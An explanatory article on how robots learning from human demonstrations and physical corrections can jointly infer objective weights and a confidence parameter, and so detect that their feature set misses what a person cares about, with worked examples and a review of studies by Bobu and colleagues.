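# Bayesian confidence estimates for detecting that a robot's representation of human intent is misaligned

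## How a robot infers what a person wants, and what its features can leave out

A robot that learns from people estimates what they want from what they do, such as giving a demonstration or pushing on its arm. It usually bases this estimate on a short, fixed list of features, which are measurable aspects of the task. If the person wants something that none of the features measure, the robot still produces an estimate, but it is wrong. To detect this, Bayesian confidence estimation has the robot also compute how well any of its possible estimates explains what the person did. If none explains it well, that is a sign that the list of features is incomplete.

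*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a household arm that carries cups. A person who wants the cups to stay close to the table pushes the arm down while it moves. The robot's software treats the table only as an obstacle to avoid hitting, so it has no measure of a cup's height above the table. In the paper's user study, a real seven-jointed arm took a cup from each of twelve participants and carried it too high on its way to the table. The robot had a measure of distance to the table in one version of the task but not in another, and the participants had the same complaint in both.

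### Features, weights and the objective

A *feature* is a function that takes a trajectory, the arm's whole path over time, and returns a number measuring one aspect of the task. For their experiments with demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues gave the robot three features. The efficiency feature adds up the squared speeds along the path. The table feature adds up the distance to the table at every time step. The laptop feature counts only the moments when the arm is within a set radius of a laptop, and it grows as the arm moves deeper inside that radius. Without the table feature, this robot would be in the same situation as the robot in the cup example.

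To rank trajectories, the robot combines its features into an *objective*, here a cost that should be as low as possible:

$$C_\theta(\mathbf{x}) = \theta_1\Phi_1(\mathbf{x}) + \dots + \theta_d\Phi_d(\mathbf{x}) = \theta^\top\Phi(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a trajectory, $\Phi_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its value on feature $i$, $d$ is the number of features, and the numbers $\theta_i$ are the *weights*. If the weight on the laptop feature is zero, the arm may pass straight over the laptop, but if the weight is large, the arm takes a detour. Many papers use a reward, which is the negative of the cost and so should be high.

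The *hypothesis space* is the set of all objectives the robot can produce by varying $\theta$. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) already used the linear form, modelling an expert as maximising a linear combination of known features. Its example was driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade off the different considerations. The method could recover the trade-off, but somebody had to supply the features first.

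Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, still use the linear form and note that features may now be hand-crafted, learned from data or generated by a large language model. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, a language model writes the code for new features when a user complains in words. The list of features has become much easier to extend, but at any given moment it is still finite and can lack an entry.

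### From behaviour to weights

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the inverse problem, *inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is harder with real people because they seldom behave optimally. One behaviour also usually fits many rewards. For example, a path that swings wide of a laptop fits either a strong or a mild wish to protect it.

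Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by keeping a probability distribution over reward functions instead of settling on one. The robot begins with a prior $P(\theta)$, its belief about the weights before it has seen anything. After observing a trajectory $\mathbf{x}$ it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{P(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\int P(\mathbf{x}\mid\bar\theta)\,P(\bar\theta)\,d\bar\theta}$$

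The left side is the *posterior*. The *likelihood*, $P(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta)$, is the probability that a person with weights $\theta$ would have behaved this way. The denominator sums the numerator over every possible setting of the weights, which makes the posterior sum to one.

Computing the likelihood requires a model of how people act on their preferences. Most work of this kind uses the *Boltzmann model*, in which a person picks better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

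$$P(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(\mathbf{x})}}{\int e^{-\beta C_\theta(\bar{\mathbf{x}})}\,d\bar{\mathbf{x}}}$$

Each trajectory receives a score that shrinks exponentially as its cost rises, and dividing by the denominator turns the scores into probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how steeply the score falls. At $\beta = 0$ every trajectory has the same score, so the model describes a person who acts at random and whose behaviour gives no information about $\theta$. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the lowest-cost trajectory and the model describes a perfect optimiser. If there were only two trajectories, with costs 1 and 2, the person would choose the lower-cost one 50% of the time at $\beta = 0$, about 73% at $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% at $\beta = 5$.

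The same model applies when a person pushes the robot. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of human input as a choice from a set of options, many of which the person never sees. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. For a correction, they are all the pushes the person could have given, and the robot translates each push into a trajectory by smoothly bending its planned path in that direction. A downward push is therefore evidence of what the person wants, because they could have pushed sideways or harder instead.

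There are good reasons for using the exponential form. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that fits the observations while assuming as little else as possible. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles, on average, for a result within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower $\beta$. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts the exponential form as the standard model.

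The Boltzmann model has known defects. Its formula comes from Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, which concerns clearly distinct options, whereas trajectories vary continuously. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether this matters by asking people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw two more paths on the right, both close variants of the original right-hand path. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left would drop to 23%, because there are more good options on the right, but 41% still went left. So the model can misjudge people even when the robot's features are complete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that inferring human preferences accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality.

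### A concern without a feature

In the cup example, the person pushes the arm down and the robot has to do something with the push. A common rule for learning from corrections compares the feature values of the pushed trajectory with those of the planned one and shifts the weights by the difference:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\big(\Phi(\mathbf{x}_{\text{pushed}}) - \Phi(\mathbf{x}_{\text{planned}})\big)$$

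Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Under this rule the robot learns from every push that changes any feature value, and a person rarely pushes the arm along only one dimension. Suppose the downward push also moves the cup slightly away from the laptop. The laptop penalty falls, so the laptop weight rises, and for the rest of the path the arm stays farther from the laptop, which the person did not ask for. The robot has no weight for height that it could adjust to bring the cup down.

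*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the reverse situation. A person pushes the robot to keep it farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. The push happens to change the cup's distance to the table, which the robot does have a feature for. The robot therefore learns to move closer to the table, even though the person's guidance was good, as it was in the previous case. The paper calls this *unintended learning*.

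*Representation misalignment* is the name for the underlying condition: the person's objective depends on something that the robot's representation, its set of features, does not capture. The earlier papers speak of a misspecified hypothesis space or objective space. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a survey of more than 100 papers, put the condition into mathematical form. Write $\phi_H$ for the person's representation of the task and $\phi_R$ for the robot's. Both observe the same sequence of states $\mathbf{s}$, the person through the senses as $\mathbf{o}_H$ and the robot through its sensors as $\mathbf{o}_R$. The alignment between the two representations is then

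$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \big\lVert F^\top\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)\big\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first term measures recoverability. A matrix $F$ converts the robot's feature values into an estimate of the person's, and the formula adds up the squared errors over all situations, using the $F$ that makes the total smallest. The remaining error measures how much of the person's representation the robot cannot reproduce. The second term penalizes the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, and a designer sets the penalty's strength $\lambda$. This discourages recording everything, which would make the robot more likely to rely on irrelevant details.

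Bobu and colleagues restrict $F$ to a matrix, which makes the conversion linear, because they want the person's representation to be *easily* recoverable and use linearity as a workable stand-in for ease. A camera image may well contain the height of a cup above a table, but extracting it takes a complicated function, and fitting that function takes a great many labelled examples from the person. In the cup example, no weighted sum of path speed and laptop proximity gives the height above the table in every situation, so an error remains for every choice of $F$.

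By linearity, if $F^\top\phi_R$ reproduces $\phi_H$ exactly, then any weighted sum of the person's features is also a weighted sum of the robot's. The person's objective, with weights $\theta_H$, therefore lies inside the robot's hypothesis space, where its weights are $F\theta_H$. The objective can also lie inside that space when the robot cannot reproduce all of the person's features. For example, the robot may lack a feature that the person perceives but gives no weight in this task, which does not impair the robot's learning.

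According to the survey, misalignment is normal because designers cannot foresee everything a user will care about. Learning directly from raw observations avoids the need for a hand-designed list of features, but it requires more varied human data than anyone can usually collect. Compact representations learned by neural networks may leave out what matters to the user. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* distinguishes three faults. A feature set may be incomplete, it may track irrelevant things, or it may be at the wrong level of abstraction, such as measuring distance to a laptop when the user means electronics in general. Confidence estimates mainly address incomplete feature sets. Merker and colleagues study a fourth problem, in which the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations carry too little information about it.

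A robot at work cannot evaluate $\psi$ because it has no access to $\phi_H$, so it can look for signs of a missing feature only in the person's behaviour. The survey presents the formula as a way to organise research rather than a procedure to run.

### Why the posterior does not reveal the gap

A Bayesian robot tracks its uncertainty but does not notice this problem unaided. As Bobu and colleagues pointed out in their 2018 paper, such methods treat human input as evidence about *which* hypothesis is correct, without checking whether *any* of them is. The cause is the denominator of Bayes' rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. A robot has features for speed and for the laptop, and it starts with three equally probable hypotheses. The first push steers the cup around the laptop. The second is the push toward the table, which also happens to move the cup slightly away from the laptop.

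| Hypothesis about the person | Likelihood of the laptop push | Likelihood of the table push | Posterior after either push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only speed counts | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 2.5% |
| Only the laptop counts | 0.60 | 0.006 | 75% |
| Both count equally | 0.18 | 0.0018 | 22.5% |

Under every hypothesis, the table push is a hundred times less probable than the laptop push. Bayes' rule divides each likelihood by their total, so the factor of a hundred cancels and the posterior is the same after either push. Repeated pushes make the problem worse, because after five independent pushes toward the table with these same likelihoods, the robot assigns more than 99% probability to the hypothesis that only the laptop matters.

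The information is present before the division, when the average likelihood across the three hypotheses is about 0.27 for the first push and 0.0027 for the second. But a small average proves little by itself, because any particular push is improbable when there is a continuum of possible pushes, and the average also depends on the value of $\beta$ that the designer fixed in advance. The width of the posterior is no better a warning. The posterior here was narrow but wrong, and after a single vague demonstration it would be wide even if the robot's features were complete.

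The survey by Bobu and colleagues distinguishes two main ways for a robot to detect its own misalignment. One is to train an ensemble of neural networks and check whether their outputs disagree. The other is the Bayesian approach based on confidence estimates, in which the robot infers both $\beta$ and the weights from the person's behaviour instead of treating $\beta$ as a constant. If the person's behaviour looks close to random under every setting of the weights, the features themselves may be inadequate.

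## Estimating confidence together with the objective

Research on learning from people has mostly fixed β in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or picked one value by rule of thumb and used it for every kind of input. A robot with a fixed β can respond to odd behaviour only by changing its belief about the weights. If the robot also estimates β, it can instead conclude that none of its objectives accounts for what the person did.

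### A belief over weights and confidence

The robot keeps a probability for every combination of weights and confidence, written $b(\theta,\beta)$. After observing a trajectory $\mathbf{x}$, it computes a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(\theta,\beta) = \frac{b(\theta,\beta)\,P(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta,\beta)}{Z}$$

The likelihood is still the Boltzmann formula, but the robot now evaluates it at many values of β. $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all combinations of θ and β. Summing $b'$ over β gives the belief about the weights alone, and summing it over the weights gives the belief about β alone. Bobu and colleagues describe the procedure as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with one more parameter to infer. Their idea of inferring β comes from work on predicting where pedestrians will walk.

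When β is fixed, a drop in likelihood that all hypotheses share cancels out in Bayes' rule. When the belief covers combinations of objective and β, strange behaviour no longer lowers every likelihood equally. The likelihood falls sharply for combinations with a high β but very little for those with β near zero, because they predict almost random behaviour anyway. Probability therefore moves from high β to low β.

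This also solves the problem that any particular push is improbable when there is a continuum of possible pushes. The same push is also improbable from someone who pushes at random, so the robot can compare the two probabilities.

The parameter β usually describes how rational a person is. In *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, Bobu (2020) instead interprets the inferred β as *situational confidence*, the extent to which any of the robot's hypotheses can explain the person's input in a given situation. A skilled and attentive person can therefore produce a very low β if they are pursuing something the robot does not measure.

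Ghosal and colleagues also replace the default β with an estimate, but for a different purpose. They give people a known reward to act on and choose the β that best fits the resulting feedback. In their grid-world simulations, they used four calibration rewards and collected feedback five times for each. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β produced much better reward estimates than a default of 1, and about as good as those produced with the true β.

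A β obtained this way measures how noisily people give a given type of feedback when the objective is known. If the robot then keeps that value fixed in use, it can again explain feedback only through the weights. Ghosal and colleagues mention that one could also fit β when the reward is unknown by averaging over possible rewards, which is close to the joint belief.

### Why β falls under every hypothesis

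To see what drives the estimate, hold one setting of θ in place and ask which β fits the observed trajectory best. The slope of the log-likelihood has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta}\log P(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta,\beta) = \bar C_\theta(\beta) - C_\theta(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\bar C_\theta(\beta)$ is the average cost that the model predicts for a person with this θ and β, and $C_\theta(\mathbf{x})$ is the cost of what the person actually did. Raising β improves the fit as long as the person's cost is below the predicted average. That average falls as β rises, and the best-fitting β is usually the one at which the two costs are equal. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) proves that in finite sequential decision problems with discounting, the reward that a Boltzmann agent actually collects likewise never decreases as β rises. The best-fitting β therefore measures how well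 the person did on a given objective, compared with the options available.

If the trajectory has the lowest possible cost under θ, the likelihood keeps rising as β increases, so no finite β is best. If its cost is at or above the unweighted average over all options, the best-fitting β is zero. The best fit depends on which trajectories the model counts as options. Including many absurd ones raises the average cost, so almost any sensible movement looks good by comparison.

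A wrong hypothesis produces a low β even when the robot's features are complete, because a demonstration that protects the laptop well usually does a mediocre job of staying near the table. The warning sign is therefore a low β under *every* θ, which a missing feature can produce. Someone who steers a cup around their own body accepts whatever speed, height and laptop distance result from the detour, and for each way of weighting those three quantities, some other trajectory would probably have scored better. Bobu and colleagues (2018) make the same argument about pushes: for each possible θ, the person could have given a better push, so no θ explains the one they gave.

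A low β also keeps the robot's belief about θ close to the prior, since near-random behaviour carries almost no information about θ. The joint update discounts the input more as β falls, so the robot needs no separate rule for ignoring it.

### A worked example with four trajectories

This example uses invented numbers. A person can choose among four trajectories for a cup, and the robot has two features, each giving a cost between 0 and 1.

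| Trajectory | Table cost | Laptop cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot considers two hypotheses about the weights, "table only" and "laptop only", and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 10). It assigns each of the six combinations a prior probability of one sixth.

Take "table only" with β = 1. The four scores are $e^{0} = 1$ for A, $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ for B, $e^{-0.9} \approx 0.407$ for C and $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$ for D. They add up to about 2.381, so the model gives A a probability of 1/2.381, or 0.42, and C a probability of 0.17. The same calculation for the other five combinations, followed by Bayes' rule, gives these results:

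| Weights | β | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of C | Posterior after A | Posterior after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 0.1 | 0.265 | 0.242 | 12.8% | 29.9% |
| Table only | 1 | 0.420 | 0.171 | 20.2% | 21.1% |
| Table only | 10 | 0.993 | 0.00012 | 47.8% | 0.015% |
| Laptop only | 0.1 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 11.6% | 29.7% |
| Laptop only | 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 7.6% | 19.4% |
| Laptop only | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.002% | 0.006% |

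If the person chooses A, the robot assigns about 81% probability to "table only" and about 48% to β = 10. Under "laptop only" the most probable β is still 0.1, but this is not a problem because "table only" explains the choice well.

Now suppose the person chooses C because it keeps the cup away from their body, a distance the robot does not measure. C is as bad as A for the laptop and much worse for the table, so nobody who cared only about those two things would prefer it to A. C has a table cost of 0.9, compared with an average of 0.6 across the four trajectories, and a laptop cost of 1, compared with an average of 0.625. Under both hypotheses the person did worse than random choice would on average, so the best-fitting β is zero. In the joint belief, the probability of β = 10 falls to about 0.02%, and the probability of "table only" rises only from 50% to 51%.

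A robot with β fixed at 10 sees the same choice and assigns 73% probability to "table only". C misses the best table cost by 0.9 and the best laptop cost by 1, so both likelihoods are tiny, but the first is about 2.7 times the second, and only this ratio matters after normalisation. The robot therefore treats a small difference between two bad explanations as evidence about what the person wants. With β fixed at 100, it would be more than 99.99% sure of "table only".

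The two robots' beliefs differ more as the choice is repeated. After five independent choices of C, the robot with β fixed at 10 assigns 99.3% probability to "table only", while the robot with the joint belief assigns it 52% and now assigns 87% to β = 0.1.

Ghosal and colleagues prove general versions of this effect. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and a higher β also concentrates the posterior on fewer rewards. If the person chooses optimally, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. They conclude that a designer without a good estimate of β should err on the low side. Underestimating β mostly slows the robot's learning, whereas overestimating it can make the robot confident in a false reward.

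The example also shows that evidence against high confidence can arrive faster than evidence for it. One choice of A raises the probability of β = 10 only from 33% to 48%, because someone acting almost at random would also choose A about a quarter of the time. A second A raises it to 75%. But if the person chooses A and then C, the probability drops to 0.06%, since a near-perfect optimiser would almost never choose C. With thousands of trajectories instead of four, a single excellent choice would be much stronger evidence of high confidence, because a random chooser would rarely make it.

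Bobu and colleagues found the same contrast with a simulated arm that had their efficiency, table and laptop features. They first used an optimiser to generate a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, and the posterior peaked at the correct weights and the highest available β. They then generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The posterior was spread almost evenly across all the weights, at the lowest values of β. Neither demonstration contained human error, so the drop in β came entirely from the missing feature.

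Whether the robot's confidence is low depends on which hypotheses it considers. Suppose the robot in the worked example also considered a person who wants the cup far from the table and close to the laptop, with both weights at about −0.71. C would be that person's favourite trajectory, and at β = 10 the model would give it a probability above 99%. The robot would then be confident in a wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues kept the weights non-negative in their work with demonstrations, which suited their features and trajectory optimiser and also rules out such explanations.

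### Why the weights need a fixed length

The joint belief has a complication that the worked example avoided by giving each hypothesis a single weight of 1. In the Boltzmann formula β and θ appear only as a product. For any positive number $c$,

$$\frac{\beta}{c}\,(c\,\theta)^\top\Phi(\mathbf{x}) = \beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\mathbf{x})$$

A table weight of 1 with β = 10 therefore predicts the same behaviour as a table weight of 10 with β = 1, and no amount of data can distinguish them. If the robot allowed both weights, one hypothesis would indicate high confidence and the other low confidence, although both describe the same person.

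Bobu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by considering only weight vectors of length one. The direction of θ then determines how the features trade off against each other, and β sets the scale. As they point out, this is equivalent to leaving θ unrestricted and defining β as its length, so confidence is in effect the length of the weight vector that best fits the person's behavior.

Economists face the same ambiguity in the logit model, which they use to predict choices such as how people travel, but they usually resolve it the opposite way. In *Note on the scale parameter*, an undated teaching note, Bierlaire explains that the data identify only the products of the scale parameter and the coefficients, so it is common to set the scale to 1 and estimate the coefficients. He adds that the scale parameter still exists even though it can't be identified, which matters when the model is applied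 in a new context. For a robot, setting the scale to 1 would make the confidence part of the length of θ, and a designer looking only at the trade-offs would miss it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that estimating the coefficient β requires a calibration reward, because β is otherwise not identifiable. Fixing the length of θ makes β identifiable by convention, but its value still has no absolute meaning. If a designer records distances in centimetres instead of metres, every distance cost becomes a hundred times larger and the best-fitting β a hundred times smaller, even though people's behaviour is unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore rely on the relative size of β and recommend calibrating any threshold on a few simulated trajectories.

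The units of the individual features matter for the same reason. Suppose the laptop cost in the example ran from 0 to 0.1 instead of from 0 to 1, and a person who cares only about the laptop chooses B, the best option. Under "laptop only" with β = 10, the likelihood of that choice would fall from 0.99 to 0.43, so the change of units alone would make an excellent demonstration look mediocre. A unit-length θ makes values of β comparable across hypotheses only if the features vary over similar ranges.

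Limiting the length also means that, once the limit is reached, one weight can grow only if others shrink. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports this problem with the length limited to one. The robot asked simulated people to compare pairs of trajectories while attending only to features that earlier demonstrations had taught poorly. As the weights on those features grew, the weights on the well-taught features shrank, and the answers contained no information that could correct this. When the demonstrations had taught one feature poorly, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined.

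A single β also implies that the person is equally careful about everything. In their work on requesting new demonstrations, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. The ambiguity then returns for each feature, because a person who does not care about a feature and a person who did not attend to it can behave the same way.

### What a Kalman filter knows about the weights

A robot can also track its uncertainty without inferring β. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) starts from the common rule that shifts the weights by the difference in feature values between the corrected and planned trajectories. That rule gives a single best estimate without indicating how reliable it is. The paper rewrites the rule as a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from a series of noisy measurements.

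The hidden quantity is the person's weights, which the filter assumes stay constant between corrections apart from a small random drift with covariance $M$. The measurement is the set of feature values along the corrected trajectory. The filter assumes that these equal the feature values of the best trajectory for the person's weights, plus Gaussian noise with covariance $N$. It keeps a mean estimate $\hat\theta$ and a covariance matrix $P$, whose diagonal holds the variance of each weight. After each correction it updates both:

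$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + K\big(\Phi(\mathbf{x}_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\mathbf{x}_{\text{planned}})\big), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (I - KH)(P + M)$$

$$K = (P+M)H^\top\big[H(P+M)H^\top + N\big]^{-1}$$

The sign in the update of $\hat\theta$ is positive because Losey and O'Malley work with rewards instead of costs. The matrix $H$ describes how much the feature values of the best trajectory would change if the weights changed slightly. The matrix $K$, the Kalman gain, replaces the single step size α and allows larger steps for weights the robot is unsure about than for weights it has already learned well. Because the relation between weights and feature values is nonlinear, the formulas use a linear approximation around the current estimate.

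The covariance is useful when a correction is ambiguous. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a user pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop that stands near a table. A robot with a single estimate learns to avoid both. A robot that also tracks covariance can have low uncertainty about the laptop and high uncertainty about the table, where the user may want the arm to go. During teaching, the robot can use the covariance to choose a starting position or virtual scene in which the next correction will reduce its uncertainty most. After teaching, it can consider weights one standard deviation away from its estimate and plan for the worst case, which in the simulations led it to avoid whatever it was still uncertain about.

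Losey and O'Malley tested the filter in 48 simulated scenes with a laptop and a table. The simulated user moved only the point on the path with the largest error, which breaks the assumption of Gaussian noise. The filter still learned faster than the rule with a single estimate. Actively choosing the scenes helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other poorly.

All of this takes the features as given. Losey and O'Malley state that the person and the robot both know them, and the filter treats any gap between expected and observed feature values as either information about the weights or random noise. As a result, the correction does not appear in the covariance formula. The robot can therefore compute the next covariance before the person touches the arm, and the method for choosing scenes depends on this.

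An example with one weight and invented numbers shows how the filter handles a push that its model explains poorly. Let the variance be 1, the noise variance 1, the drift zero and $H$ equal to 1. The gain is then 0.5 and the new variance is 0.5. A push that changes the feature value by 0.1 moves the estimate by 0.05, and a push that changes it by 5 moves the estimate by 2.5. A feature change of 5 is more than three times the standard deviation of about 1.4 that the filter expects, yet the variance falls to 0.5 in both cases. The size of the gap between the observed and expected change could serve as a warning, but this update uses it only to move the mean. A person who keeps pushing the arm away from their body can therefore make the robot steadily more certain about their preference regarding the table.

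A covariance can be misleading even when the robot has all the right features. Merker and colleagues summarised what a robot had learned from demonstrations as a Gaussian, which they treated as reliable only for the features the demonstrator had attended to. In their simulations, they discarded the Gaussian for the neglected features and pulled the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. After five questions, this had improved the learned reward by 13% on average compared with the standard method.

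The two measures are therefore complementary. The covariance shows which weights need more teaching, assuming the features are adequate, while a low β under every θ casts doubt on that assumption. The filter also takes less computation, since it needs only a few operations on small matrices and a replanned path. To compute the joint belief, the robot has to sum the scores of all the trajectories the person could have chosen, for every combination of θ and β. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this was not possible in real time while a person is pushing the arm, because the weights are continuous and may be numerous. With a recorded demonstration, the robot can do the calculation afterwards.

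## Estimating confidence from recorded demonstrations

In 2020 Bobu and colleagues designed an offline procedure for computing the joint belief from recorded demonstrations, and tried it with twelve people. To record a demonstration, the person either steers the arm remotely or guides it by hand in gravity compensation, a mode in which the motors cancel the arm's weight. In both cases the person decides the whole path, so the procedure treats the cost as a function of the path alone.

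### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

The joint belief over θ and β depends on two sums that no computer can evaluate exactly. One is the denominator of the Boltzmann model, which sums over every possible trajectory. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues store a trajectory as 21 waypoints, or 147 joint angles for a seven-jointed arm. Even if each angle could take only ten values, there would be $10^{147}$ trajectories.

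The other sum, the denominator of Bayes' rule, covers every combination of θ and β. Each of its terms has its own Boltzmann denominator, because changing θ or β changes the score of every trajectory. Bobu and colleagues call the problem doubly intractable and replace both sums with finite ones.

### The procedure step by step

1. Choose the features. The robot in these experiments had the efficiency, table and laptop features.
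2. List the candidate weights. Each of the three weights can be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 27 combinations. Dropping the all-zero combination and scaling the others to length one leaves 19 different vectors, because pairs such as (0.5, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) become identical.
3. List the candidate values of β. There are nine, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.
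4. Build a set $\mathcal{X}$ of 1,500 trajectories to stand in for everything the person could have done. For each one, draw a random weight vector of length one and let TrajOpt, an off-the-shelf trajectory optimiser, find a good collision-free path for those weights.
5. Give all 171 combinations of θ and β the same prior probability.
6. For each demonstration $\mathbf{x}$, update every combination:

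$$b(\theta,\beta) \leftarrow \frac{1}{Z}\; b(\theta,\beta)\; \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\mathbf{x})}}{\sum_{\bar{\mathbf{x}}\in\mathcal{X}} e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\bar{\mathbf{x}})}}$$

$Z$ again makes the probabilities add up to one, and the belief after one demonstration serves as the prior for the next.

The update takes little computation. The 171 sums over trajectories involve about 257,000 scores, and the robot can reuse the sums for every demonstration with the same scene, start and goal. Most of the computation goes into preparing the 1,500 trajectories, since each requires its own run of the optimiser.

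The size of $\mathcal{X}$ also sets a baseline, since any demonstration has a likelihood of about 1/1,500 when β is close to zero. A high β gains probability only if some θ makes the demonstration more likely than that.

### What the approximations cost

The grid of weights is coarse, with each of its 19 directions between 16 and 27 degrees from its nearest neighbour, so a person's real priorities may fall between directions. Their demonstration will then look slightly suboptimal under all the nearby hypotheses, which lowers the best-fitting β even though no feature is missing. A finer grid reduces this error but requires more computation, and Bobu and colleagues consider the extra computation acceptable for offline use.

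The grid for β is less of a problem, because neighbouring values differ by a factor of about three, which is enough to tell high confidence from low. A peak at 100, the largest value in the grid, means only that β is at least that large.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method of sampling trajectories has no theoretical justification and describe it as a heuristic that worked well in practice. The exact Boltzmann denominator covers every possible path, including clumsy ones, whereas each path in $\mathcal{X}$ is a good solution for some set of weights. A three-component weight vector of unit length can vary in only two dimensions, so the sampled paths lie on a two-dimensional surface in a space of well over a hundred dimensions, except where the optimiser finds different solutions for the same weights. Sampling this way also makes the test stricter, because the robot compares the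 person's movement with optimised paths instead of arbitrary ones.

The number of similar trajectories in the sample also affects the confidence estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of the 1,500 trajectories protect the laptop as well as the demonstration does, and the rest do far worse. Under "laptop only" with a high β, the demonstration has a likelihood of about 1/50, which is thirty times the baseline. If the sample contained 500 such trajectories, the likelihood would be about 1/500, only three times the baseline, so the same demonstration would provide ten times weaker evidence for high confidence.

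In *LESS is More*, Bobu and colleagues measured how much the inference depends on which trajectories are sampled. They recorded 12 people guiding a robot arm, then repeated the inference with ten different sets of trajectories at each of five set sizes, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories. They compared the Boltzmann model with LESS, their alternative, which gives a trajectory less weight if many others have similar feature values. For single demonstrations of avoiding a laptop, the Boltzmann results varied significantly more between sets than the LESS results did when the sets had up to 100 trajectories. With 300 or 1,000 trajectories, this difference disappeared. In one example from a table task, two sets of 100 trajectories led the Boltzmann model to the same most probable weights but different degrees of certainty.

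A sample of 1,500 is above the sizes at which this instability was a problem. However, the experiment compared beliefs about the weights and did not test β separately. A larger sample also cannot correct a bias in how the trajectories were chosen, because it leaves out the same kinds of trajectories.

### Twelve people guide the arm

For the main study, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint JACO arm. After some practice, the participants moved a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, past a laptop, to just above a table. The researchers told them what to prioritise during the task, and chose the robot's features only after recording the demonstrations. The robot always had the same three features, so whether it could explain a demonstration depended on the instruction the person had received. The researchers computed one belief from each demonstration alone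 and another from all 12 together.

In the laptop condition, participants had to keep the arm away from the laptop, for which the robot had a feature. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights, which put all the weight on the laptop feature. The other two were noisy and came too close to the laptop. A robot that evaluated each demonstration separately would have lacked high confidence in those two cases, even though its features were complete.

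Pooling all 12 demonstrations still led to the correct weights, but β peaked at about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration. The belief also became more concentrated around its peak. β can be lower even though the belief is more concentrated because the procedure fits a single β to all the demonstrations, both careful and careless.

An example with invented numbers reproduces both effects. The only hypothesis is "laptop only", and 100 of the 1,500 sampled trajectories avoid the laptop at cost 0, while the other 1,400 pass over it at cost 1. After one demonstration that avoids the laptop, the values 10, 30 and 100 for β have about 25% probability each, because they predict the demonstration almost equally well. If ten people avoid the laptop and two do not, the best-fitting β is about 4.2, and the grid value 3 receives more than 99.9% of the probability. The robot is then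 more certain of β than after one demonstration, but the value is lower. A β of 10 or more would make the two failures too improbable, while a β of 1 would predict many more of them.

Bobu and colleagues describe the pooled β of about 1 as relatively high. It is the middle value on their grid, so it is high mainly compared with the estimates when a feature is missing.

For comparison, participants in the body condition had to keep the robot's arm away from their body to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes, and the robot had no feature for that distance. In the single demonstration that the paper shows in detail, the belief was spread over all 19 weight vectors, with most of the probability on low values of β. Pooling all 12 demonstrations moved even more probability to the lowest values.

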